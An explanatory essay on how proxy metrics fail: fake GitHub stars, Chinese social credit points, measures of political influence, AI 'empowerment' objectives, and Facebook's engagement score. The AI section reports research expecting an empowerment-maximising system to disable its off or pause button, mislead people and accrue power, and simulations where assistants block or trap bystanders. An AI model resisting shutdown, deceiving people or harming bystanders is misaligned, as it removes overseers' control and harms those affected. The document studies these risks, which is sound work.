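*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else. It also searched for large groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within short periods, as a star seller's accounts would when filling orders. The search found six million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects that had apparently run campaigns to collect them. At the peak in July 2024, these projects made up 16.7% of all projects that received at least 50 stars that month,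 although fake stars never exceeded about 1% of all stars.

Some of the flagged accounts may be genuine. But by January 2025, 90% of the projects with suspected campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. Judging by their names, most were probably malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. One project that He and colleagues examined contained code that stole cryptocurrency. It had 111 stars, at least 109 of them probably fake, so anyone who ran it because of its stars misplaced their trust in the way O'Neill warns about.

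Fake stars seem to attract little real interest. In He and colleagues' analysis, 1% more fake stars in one month went with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, followed by a small decrease. By comparison, 1% more real stars went with 0.36% more real stars the next month. Owners who buy stars may also run their projects badly, so these figures do not establish the effect of the fake stars.

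Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, avoided this problem by choosing the projects at random. They added stars to 100 of 622 new software packages. Of these, 75 received stars only from people the researchers knew, and their median count rose by 19. The other 25 also received bought stars, and their median count rose by 69. Neither group gained a detectable number of downloads over the following months. In a second experiment, Shen and Sood used a script to add about 100 downloads to each of 4,814 packages, and again found no detectable effect on later downloads.

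The manipulations were deliberately small, and downloads vary so much that the second experiment could rule out only average effects larger than about 73% of the mean. Developers may ignore stars, or 69 stars may have been too few to influence them. Shen and Sood add that AI coding tools often choose packages with little human oversight, so the scrutiny that might protect developers is largely absent.

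*Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026) examined 808,042 stars for 15 popular toolkits for building AI agents, up to March 2026. It flagged a star as suspicious if at least two of three conditions held: the account was no more than a week old, its profile was empty, or the project received at least 50 stars in the same hour. This flagged 27.7% of the stars for Langflow, 16.8% for AutoGPT and 5.9% for OpenAI's toolkit. Real enthusiasm can produce the same signs. AutoGPT, for example, gained 111,967 stars in April 2023, when demonstrations of it spread widely on social media.

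Zhang and colleagues propose the number of code contributors per 1,000 stars as a better sign of adoption. LangChain had about 41, AutoGPT about 9 and Langflow about 5. Langflow had more stars than LangChain but only 707 code contributors, compared to LangChain's 5,362. The products also differ, since Langflow is designed for people who want to write little code. Contributing code takes more effort than clicking a star, but people can game this measure too, for example by submitting AI-generated changes.

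Stars still carry some information about popularity. He and colleagues cite earlier research that found a moderate correlation between stars and actual use. Stars are weakest as evidence that code is safe when a project is small and unfamiliar, because a hundred bought stars can make up almost the whole count.

### Rongcheng's points scheme

The Chinese city of Rongcheng gives every adult resident a composite score. According to the South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China's social credit system*, residents start with 1,000 points, can gain or lose points in more than 200 ways, and receive a grade from AAA to D.

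A reporter for the South China Morning Post followed Yang Qiuyun, one of ten "information gatherers" in a village in Rongcheng, who recorded her neighbours' good deeds with pen and paper. One man earned 2 points for spending eight hours installing a basketball hoop, and another earned 30 for donating a television screen worth 3,000 yuan (about $445). Two villagers received 10 points each for having a son in the army in Tibet. At these rates, donating the screen earned as many points as 120 hours of unpaid work, and having a son in the army in Tibet earned as many as 40 hours, so a villager with money could overtake one who had given weeks of labour.

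The pressure to earn points seems to have varied. In the village, public noticeboards showed red stars and flags beside people's names. In the centre of Rongcheng, a fifteen-minute drive away, few people on the streets had heard of the scheme, so most had no reason to game their scores, even though the government had spent seven years setting up and promoting the scheme.

SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, a brief from a Stanford University research centre, describes a similar scheme in a town given the pseudonym Meritown. Researchers did fieldwork there between 2019 and 2022, including more than 100 interviews with residents and officials. Adults in Meritown also started with 1,000 points. A local government office ran the scheme, supervised by the mayor and the local Communist Party secretary, so the authorities controlled what counted as good conduct.

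These schemes are local. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, an analysis by the German research institute MERICS, reports that there will be no single national score for individual behaviour. It also says that China has ended or limited pilot projects that used points to steer people's behaviour beyond what the law requires.

The village's points carry some information, since neighbours can see from the noticeboard who has been earning them, but they are weaker evidence of trustworthiness. A man may install a basketball hoop and never repay his debts, and his son's posting to Tibet has no bearing on whether he keeps his promises. Someone deciding whether to lend him money would learn more from Yang's individual entries than from his total.

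## Tracking control over decisions as a measure of influence

Whoever decided how many points each good deed earns in Rongcheng has influence, but a villager's total does not show who that was. One obvious way to measure influence is to record who gets their way when a group makes decisions.

### Who prevailed in New Haven

The political scientist Robert Dahl built a famous study on this idea. Floyd Hunter had earlier argued that a small elite ruled Atlanta, and C. Wright Mills had argued the same about the whole country. The sociologist Domhoff, a critic of Dahl, quotes Dahl's complaint from 1958 that neither had seriously tried to "examine an array of specific cases".

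In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl tracked who controlled decisions in New Haven. According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, he looked at decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and judged people influential if they successfully initiated proposals. Different people were most influential in each area, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. A composite score would have hidden this, because someone who dominated decisions about schools could have had the same total as someone who won occasionally in all three areas.

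Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that people can also exercise power by keeping an issue from coming up. Suppose a landlord sits on a town council, and the other members know she will stop supporting the new school if anyone proposes rent control, so nobody proposes it. The council votes forty times that year on other matters, and she loses thirty of those votes. A count of decisions won would rank her among the weakest members, although she got what she wanted most.

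Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, replied that these "nondecisions" can be studied by analysing decisions. A researcher who learned that the landlord had made a threat could study it as a decision. But if her colleagues only guessed how she would react, there may be no event to study. Dahl later revised his definition of power, partly to cover people who act on such guesses.

Silence is also hard to interpret. The political theorist Steven Lukes argued in 1974 that people may not raise an issue because others have shaped what they want. One of his cases was Gary, Indiana, where steelworkers put up with polluted air. Baldwin points out that Lukes assumed the air could be cleaned without job losses. If it could not, the workers may have preferred to keep their jobs.

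Baldwin also defends Dahl. Dahl's book used six measures of influence, and Bachrach and Baratz attacked only one of them. Their objection is therefore stronger against a simple tally of decisions won than against Dahl's study as a whole.

### Powerful or lucky

A tally can also give someone too much credit. *Power and Luck* (2012) quotes the political philosopher Brian Barry's definition of luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying". He defines *decisiveness* as how much that probability rises if you try. How often someone succeeds when she tries is therefore the sum of her luck and her decisiveness.

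Suppose a committee of seven takes ten votes, each decided by 5 to 2 or more, and one member is on the winning side in nine of them. Switching her vote would not have changed any of the results. In the nine she won, the majority would still have been at least 4 to 3, and in the tenth it would have grown. If her vote was her only means of influence, her luck was 90% and her decisiveness was zero.

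A colleague gets what he wants in six decisions out of ten, but would have got it in only two if he had stayed at home. His luck, the share he would have won anyway, is 20%, and his decisiveness, the share he won by taking part, is 40 percentage points. Another colleague gets what she wants in nine decisions out of ten, but would have got it in the same nine without taking part, so her decisiveness is zero. A ranking by decisions won puts her ahead by nine to six, even though only he changed any outcomes.

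Meeting minutes aren't enough to determine how much a committee member influenced decisions, because she may have persuaded three colleagues over lunch, or the chair may have drafted a motion to please her. Meetings she missed might suggest what the committee would have done without her, provided she didn't choose which ones to miss based on the agenda.

### Votes of 50, 49 and 1

Anyone who knows the voting rules can calculate how often each member could be decisive. According to Lumen Learning's teaching page *Weighted Voting*, Lionel Penrose created the usual method in 1946 and John Banzhaf reintroduced it in 1965. For each member, the *Banzhaf index* counts the winning coalitions that would lose if that member left.

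Suppose three parties have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. There are three winning coalitions:

| Parties voting yes | Total votes | Critical parties |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | both |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | both |
| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | only the party with 50 |

The largest party is critical three times and the others once each, five times in all, so their shares of power are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The party with 49 votes has no more power than the party with 1, because together they have only 50 votes, so each can pass a motion only with the largest party.

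Small changes in votes can have large effects on power. If the largest party loses one vote to the smallest, the parties have 49, 49 and 2. Any two of them can now pass a motion, so each has a third of the power. If the largest party instead gains one vote from the second, it has 51 and all the power.

The index treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely. The party with 49 votes is then on the winning side five times in eight, but its vote changes the result only one time in four. A party with no power would still be on the winning side half the time by chance.

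Real parties' votes can be correlated, unlike coin tosses. If the parties with 50 and 1 votes always vote together, the party with 49 never affects the result. Correlation also matters in large electorates. If voters tossed coins, each voter in an electorate 100 times larger would be about 10 times less likely to decide the result. In actual American and European elections, the chance falls by a factor closer to 100.

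The index also leaves out who sets the agenda, who persuades whom, and how much each decision matters. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) distinguishes the power that the index measures from the power that members actually have, and discusses the objection that the first kind is worthless. The index seems useful for designing rules, since a constitution has to work whoever wins the seats, but it is a poor guide to which party got its way in a particular year.

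### How to win more decisions without more influence

Suppose the woman from the opening example joins her club's committee to lower the membership fee. She measures her influence by counting the decisions her side wins. If she then tries to raise that number, she can do so in several easy ways. These are deduced from the incentive and have not been drawn from a study.

She could multiply trivial decisions. Suppose the committee makes ten decisions and she wins five, one of them on how to spend £2,000 on supplies. If she splits that one into twenty votes on £100 each and wins them all, she wins 24 decisions out of 29. Her success rate rises from 50% to 83%, but the club buys the same supplies.

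She could also vote with whichever side looks likely to win. Her score would then be almost all luck in Barry's sense, and she would have a reason never to propose a lower fee, since she might lose.

Finally, she could take decisions away from others, for example by choosing the music that the volunteers used to choose. This gives her more control but doesn't change the fee, and the volunteers lose some of their control and may stop coming.

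She could weight decisions by importance, but that would give her a reason to exaggerate the importance of the ones she wins. Counting only votes in which she was decisive would remove the reward for following the majority, but it would also reward her for holding back her support until the committee is one vote short, even on motions she favours.

### Follower counts

People often judge influence online by follower count. *Measuring User Influence in Twitter* (Cha, Haddadi and colleagues, 2010) compared this count with how often other users passed on (retweeted) a person's messages and how often they mentioned the person by name. The study covered some 6 million users in 2009, according to The Journalist's Resource.

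Users with many followers did not necessarily get many retweets or mentions, and Cha and colleagues concluded that follower count alone reveals very little about a user's influence. This may be because some people politely follow back anyone who follows them, though the evidence for this is anecdotal. The most influential users could be influential on a variety of topics, but gaining influence took concerted effort, such as tweeting about only one topic.

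Retweets and mentions are closer to influence than followers are, because another person has to do something. But they are still proxies, since someone may retweet a message she already agreed with or mention a politician to mock him. An account that quickly repeats news that would have spread anyway also resembles the committee member who wins nine votes in ten. The study shows that the measures give different results, but not which users changed anybody's mind.

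### Giving an AI system the objective of empowering people

Some AI researchers have proposed measures of human power as objectives for AI systems, so that an assistant could help someone without guessing what she wants. A wrong guess can do harm, whereas unlocking a door, for example, is useful for many purposes.

The oldest measure of this kind is *empowerment*, the largest amount of information that a person's actions could carry about what happens next. If her actions have predictable results, her empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes she can tell apart, so someone who can reach eight different rooms has 3 bits of empowerment.

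*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants. It trains an assistant to complete text that a language model can easily predict, and to stop when the text becomes hard to predict. The assistant writes the routine code and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. A predictable line can still matter, though, for example if it contains a security mistake that most programmers make.

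Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, build a different measure from the goals a person could reach:

1. For each possible goal *g*, the system estimates *V*(*g*), the probability that the person would reach it if she tried. The estimate allows for mistakes, habits and what other people are likely to do.
2. It raises each probability to a power ζ and adds them up: *X* = Σ *V*(*g*)^ζ. Her power is log₂ *X*, in bits.
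3. It combines everyone's power into *U* = −(Σ *X*^−ξ)^η, where the sum now runs over people.
4. It chooses actions that tend to raise *U* now and in future.

In their experiment, Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2, ξ to 1 and η to 1.1. This value of ζ makes the measure risk-averse. If a person can choose between two certain outcomes, *X* is 2 and she has 1 bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, *X* is 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and she has 0 bits. If ζ were 1, she would have the same power in both situations.

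The value of ξ makes the measure penalize inequality. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes and another between eight. Together they have 4 bits, and the sum inside the brackets is 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. If each could choose between four outcomes, the total would still be 4 bits, but the sum would be 0.5. A smaller sum means a higher *U*, so the system ranks the equal split higher.

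Heitzig and Potham especially wanted to protect a person's last choice. If two people have two options each, the sum is 1. Taking one option from one of them raises that person's part of the sum alone to 1, so no gain for the other person can make up for it. This protection is limited. If three people have two options each, the sum is 1.5. Leaving one of them with no choice and giving the other two eight options each lowers the sum to 1.25, which counts as an improvement.

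A follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), gives the general rule that gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others who also start with two options cannot outweigh the loss of one person's last choice. With ξ at 10, that is 1,023 people. The paper derives the formulas from explicit requirements, such as that adding a goal nobody can reach should change nothing. These requirements narrow the range of formulas, but somebody still has to decide how strongly to protect the weakest.

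### What such a system would do

Because the measure allows for human error, adding options can lower it. Suppose a person picks the option she wants from a menu of *k* with probability 20/(*k* + 19). With 19 options, she succeeds about 53% of the time and *X* is about 5.3. With 100 options, she succeeds about 17% of the time and *X* falls to 2.8. Heitzig and Potham's system would offer her about 19 options, while a system maximising the older measure would offer as many as it could.

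The system would also sometimes check an order before carrying it out. In an example from the 2026 paper, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time. Asking her to confirm once raises her chance of getting what she wanted, slightly discounted for delay, from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking her a second time would lower it a little, because she might fail to confirm a correct order.

The 2025 paper tested the objective in a small simulated world. A human stood behind a locked door, and the robot did not know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is encouraging, but the simulation had only one human, so it could not show how a robot pursuing this objective would divide power between people.

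Heitzig and Potham also expect less welcome behaviour. The system would probably disable a button that destroys it, since it could no longer help anyone, and it might disable a pause button if it considered its help important enough. It might mislead people about one another if that made them cooperate better. It might also gain more power for itself than for the people it helps.

Heitzig and Potham note that such things would happen only when they increase total human power, so it is unclear whether to count them as undesirable. That defence assumes that the measure is right, but they expect the measure to miss important aspects of power, so they limit how hard the system optimises. In the 2026 version, the system is 2^β times as likely to choose an action as an alternative that would bring one bit less long-term human power, which means twice as likely when β is 1 and 32 times as likely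 when β is 5. A lower β reduces the damage from a flaw in the measure, but also makes the system less helpful where the measure is right.

### Helping one person at another's expense

A measure of one person's power leaves out everyone else's. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) built simulated grids with an assistant, a user and a bystander. They trained assistants on four measures of the user's influence or choice, including an estimate of empowerment. In their first examples, the user and the bystander each earned a reward for reaching the same star, and they could stand on it together, so neither had to lose. In one grid, the assistants trained on each of the four measures blocked the bystander's hallway with a box.

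*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a later version of the work, used 400 randomly generated layouts. Yang and colleagues counted a bystander as disempowered if she had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that moved at random. They also trained assistants to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment. Each row covers 100 layouts.

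| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Across all the layouts, the figures are 39% for the empowerment objective and 66% for goal inference. The difference could be due to chance in the top two rows but not in the bottom two. So the empowerment objective often harmed bystanders, but goal inference harmed them more often where the assistant had the most freedom to act. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated her movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumed that she would move at random, so the assistant using it had less reason to freeze her.

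Some of the harm came from doing nothing. In one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant learned to leave her there because the user never needed to go to that spot.

The obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts. An assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, a much larger share than in the 400 random layouts, so that figure does not estimate how often this happens in general. With the combined objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The sum gave both people equal weight, though there is no correct weight. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate would protect the weaker person more strongly than a plain sum.

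### Five hundred and twelve ways to achieve nothing

Even with only one person present, an assistant can raise her empowerment without helping her. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can offer her one of two control panels:

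- The first has seven switches that do nothing she cares about. At each step she can flip one or leave them alone, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. She can reach none of her goals.
- The second lets her reach any of the four goals. There are only 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits.

An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore gives her the useless switches. This is the same trick as splitting the supplies budget into twenty votes. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this mistake because her score is 2 bits with the second panel, while with the first she has no power.

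Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also examine how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from what happens. This measure fails differently, because it can stay the same when outcomes get worse. Suppose a device with two buttons gives people what they want 90% of the time. If someone swaps the wires, each button produces the other's result and people never get what they want. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out what they were trying to do, so the measure stays at 0.9 bits.

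In simulations designed to exclude both problems, the measures were correlated, but the best of 50 situations often differed depending on the measure used. It was the same under empowerment and the observer's measure 57.8% of the time, but under the observer's measure and a measure based on reaching goals only 41.8% of the time.

Measuring the goals people can reach has its own weakness: somebody has to list the goals. If the list leaves out seeing an old friend, a system can take that possibility away without lowering the score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising such a measure could also game the choice of list, and they don't claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective alone. They propose using logs to measure how often users achieve what they set out to do, compared with chance. They would keep this measure out of training and use it only for evaluation.

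Logs of successes would still miss cases where an assistant changes what a person believes or wants, which is close to the kind of power Lukes described. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for this in real conversations with AI assistants. In one example, an assistant leads a person to believe that an area is degraded scrubland when it is a forest with endangered species. That person could then win a vote to build there and count it as a success. A system trained to persuade could have this effect without removing any options. The study does not count every change in behaviour or loss of skill as disempowerment. Privacy restrictions also limited it to single conversations, so it could not follow how a person's beliefs changed over months of use.

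## Facebook's score for meaningful social interactions

Researchers have tried most of these measures of human power only in small simulations, but Facebook applied a composite score for social connection to billions of people's feeds. Leaked documents show how its staff built the score and kept revising it.

In *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), Adam Mosseri announced a change to the News Feed, the personalised list of posts people see when they open Facebook. The company would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher up. Posts from friends and family would take priority over posts from publishers and businesses. Posts that goad people into commenting, known as "engagement bait", would not count as meaningful. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he wanted to strengthen users' relationships and improve their wellbeing, and expected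 them to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

The company also had a reason it publicised less. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Wall Street Journal, 2021) that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. People had been writing fewer original posts for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped this. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. They never established the cause of the decline, though they suspected that professionally made videos were crowding out posts by ordinary people.

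Keeping up friendships and raising Facebook's engagement figures often go together. A woman who comments on an old friend's post does both. But two strangers insulting each other under a news story also raise the engagement figures.

Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied the documents behind these accounts and gave them to regulators and Congress. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former employee warns that many of the documents are casual posts by staff who had no part in the decisions. Staff opinions on the score's effects therefore call for more caution than its weights, which come from a note listing the final values.

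### Setting the weights in a month

Facebook chose its new goal in November 2017 and had a first version of the score ready by the end of the year. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a 2021 CNN article by Metz, describes how staff decided how much a comment should count compared with a like.

They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Many put little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's own friends.

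Staff also looked at experiments in which some posts received a few more likes and others a few more comments. They used the results to predict how many original posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. This tied the weights to the decline in posting, since a comment could earn a high weight by encouraging its recipient to post again, whether or not it brought the two people closer. The final numbers also depended on trial and error and on judgement:

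| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Substantial comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The two press accounts differ on the points for event responses. Metz reports 15 points for an RSVP, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30 for an RSVP and 5 for a "reply to an invite".

A comment counted as substantial if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so "You are a complete idiot" would qualify but "So happy for you" would not. Four substantial comments at full weight were worth 120 points regardless of what they said, more than the score for 100 likes.

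Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were. It was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers, so a stranger's substantial comment earned 9 points, more than a close friend's like or emoji reaction. If close friends' interactions counted in full, closeness could change an interaction's value about threefold, while its type could change it thirtyfold. This is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which people cared more about who was interacting with them.

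### From points to a ranked feed

To rank posts, Facebook had to estimate these points before anyone had interacted. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, pieced together the method in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). For each post that a user might see, a trained model predicts the probability of each type of interaction. The score is then roughly

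closeness × (weight₁ × probability₁ + weight₂ × probability₂ + …)

Suppose a user's friend posts a holiday photo and a link to a provocative article. The model predicts a 40% chance that the user will like the photo and a 1% chance that she will write a substantial comment on it, so the photo scores 0.4 + (0.01 × 30) = 0.7. For the article, the chances are 5% and 4%, so it scores 0.05 + (0.04 × 30) = 1.25. She sees the article first, although she is eight times as likely to like the photo.

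Narayanan argues that the closeness multiplier was a deliberate attempt to avoid optimising for engagement alone. If Facebook had wanted only engagement, it could have let the model learn how much each user responds to friends. Multiplying by closeness favours friends' posts even when a stranger's post would get more response. Facebook presumably hoped that this would make people more satisfied in the long run.

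### More interaction and worse feeds

A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company tried the score at several strengths on some of its users before launch. Hagey and Horwitz describe further tests in August 2018, in which the score slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. Time spent on the platform went down, as Zuckerberg had predicted. According to a November 2019 research note that Metz quotes, interaction and daily use also rose during 2018, but people spent more time looking at their News Feeds. The two accounts may refer to different periods or different measures of time.

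The gains were uneven. In April 2018, Facebook found that ranking posts by the score was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. By the end of September, the company was mixing more video into the feed in 11 countries. Early in 2019, the ranking team concluded that raising the score no longer got people to open Facebook more often.

There is less evidence on whether the score achieved its stated aim. According to one internal memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. That supports taking closeness into account. But when Facebook repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse.

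The Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal had broken that March and caused the largest fall in public sentiment towards Facebook in the company's history, so some people may have rated their feeds lower out of anger at the company. A comparison group would help to rule this out, and Facebook may have had one. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists internal documents about an experiment on users' responses to changes made in mid-2018. Neither the memo nor the surveys measured whether friends had become closer.

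People who made posts for a living also complained. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that divisive material was spreading while articles about animals and self-care struggled. He cited a list of things that white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had a financial interest in the matter, as its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018.

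In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported similar complaints from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties may prefer to blame Facebook for their own choices, but hearing similar complaints from several countries makes the accounts more credible.

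Outside data are of limited help in judging the score's effect. A security firm found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in 15 months. But those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have made people angrier whatever Facebook did.

Facebook's usual experiments could easily have missed a change in how political parties behave. They compare users who get a new ranking with users who keep the old one. If a party turns negative to suit the new ranking, both groups see its nastier posts, so the difference between them understates the harm. Narayanan argues more generally that such experiments rely on the assumption that each user's behaviour is independent of everyone else's, which is false for harms to a whole society.

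Haugen's lawyers alleged that Facebook had misled investors by claiming to prioritise meaningful interactions while promoting divisive misinformation. In CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, the company replies that polarisation had been growing in the United States for decades before Facebook existed, and was falling in some countries where Facebook use had risen. That fairly answers the claim that Facebook created political division, but doesn't address whether the score made it worse. The spokeswoman told Metz that the score was no "sea change", because Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares in its ranking. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that a separate team worked on limiting the damage.

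### Changing the weights

Data scientists at Facebook found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They focused on a part of the algorithm called "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), which promoted a post if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. In early tests, reducing this boost for posts about politics and health limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

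Anna Stepanov, who led work on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", which meant the company was using the score to decide whether to correct the score's faults.

In 2020 Facebook cut the weight on reshares to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this gave a further advantage to posts that provoke arguments, since divisive posts reliably get comments, though he says he can't tell for certain from the available documents.

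Penalties outside the formula could fail too. Nieman Lab (2021) describes how Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems classified as harmful, which pushed most such posts well down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and they stayed at the top even with half that score.

### The angry reaction

Facebook introduced emoji reactions, including "love", "haha" and "angry", about two years before the new score. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that in 2017 its ranking algorithm began counting each reaction as five likes. Choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than clicking "like", so the company took it as a sign that a post had made a stronger impression.

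One employee asked whether the score would fill the feed with controversial posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse or low-quality news. The meaning of a reaction also depends on context. Someone may click "angry" in sympathy when a friend's bicycle is stolen. In December 2019 a Facebook employee noted that people in Myanmar found "haha" insulting on a post that was not meant to be funny.

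At that time, all reactions still had the same weight. Facebook later cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 it told staff that the weight would fall to zero around 1 October. Public relations played a part in the choice of zero. According to the July proposal, the communications department had been consulted about whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend to outsiders.

Nieman Lab reported that after the change, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. So the angry reaction's weight seems to have done harm without increasing engagement. But Facebook had planned other changes for the same date, such as adjusting the weights of other reactions and no longer counting deleted comments. Unless the data scientists tested the angry reaction separately, those changes may account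 for part of the improvement. A spokeswoman said that Facebook was still working to identify and show less of the content that gives people bad experiences, including posts with an unusual share of angry reactions.

In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues tracked the pages of 40 news organisations in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). Reactions to the pages' posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, then rose after Facebook reversed its policy on news in 2025.

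### What people engage with and what they say they want

A study of Twitter, now called X, gives clearer evidence about ranking by engagement. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of these posts in random order and were asked, among other things, whether they wanted to see posts like them.

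The table shows how ratings of the algorithm's choices differed from ratings of the most recent posts. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings of the most recent posts varied.

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Anger that readers felt after political posts | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such posts, all subjects | +0.06 |
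| Wanting to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed than with the chronological one. But judged by what people said they wanted, the algorithmic feed was barely better overall and worse for political content.

Milli and colleagues also reordered about twenty posts for each reader by whether the reader had said yes, no or indifferent to seeing more like them. The top ten were less angry and less hostile than the algorithm's choices, but almost entirely because they included fewer posts from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts greatly reduced the hostility without increasing the share of posts from the reader's own side.

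This exercise was exploratory and used a small pool of posts, about half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen. Twitter's algorithm also had different components from Facebook's score, so the study tests the general approach and not Facebook's particular weights. It measured reactions to single posts, and those reactions may fade. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking did not significantly change users' political polarisation over periods of up to three months. Like Facebook's own tests, that experiment could not detect a change in what people choose to post.

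Engagement and stated wishes may diverge partly because people reply to posts they dislike. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026) found that X's algorithm amplified posts at odds with many users' values, especially those of Democrats. It suggests that Democrats reply to such posts to argue, and that the algorithm then shows them more because they replied. The study did not test this explanation causally. Facebook's weight of 30 for any substantial comment could have had the same effect.

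### Estimating who is close

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), an antitrust case against Facebook's parent company, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the share of Americans' Facebook time spent on content from friends had fallen to 17%. He attributed the decline mainly to people posting less in public and sending more private messages. So the score did not lastingly revive original posting, one of the aims behind it.

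Users tell Meta in surveys that they want more posts from friends. But when Facebook showed some users 20% more of these posts and others 20% fewer, time spent hardly changed in either group. The judge took this as a sign that users' actions do not support what they say. That may be reasonable for deciding which apps compete for users' time, but time is a poor measure of what a friend's post is worth. Someone may spend ten seconds reading that an old friend is ill, then close the app and call her.

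In March 2026 Meta described a newer way of measuring closeness. It uses the measure to recommend short videos that a user's friends have liked, with a small bubble that the user can tap to start a conversation with the friend. It does not recommend new friends. Two models estimate which friends matter most:

- The first learns from a survey that asks randomly chosen users whether they feel close to a particular connection in real life. It predicts the answer for other pairs from information such as mutual friends and how the two people interact. Meta runs it every week on trillions of connections.
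- The second learns from what people do when they see the bubbles, such as liking, commenting on or resharing the video.

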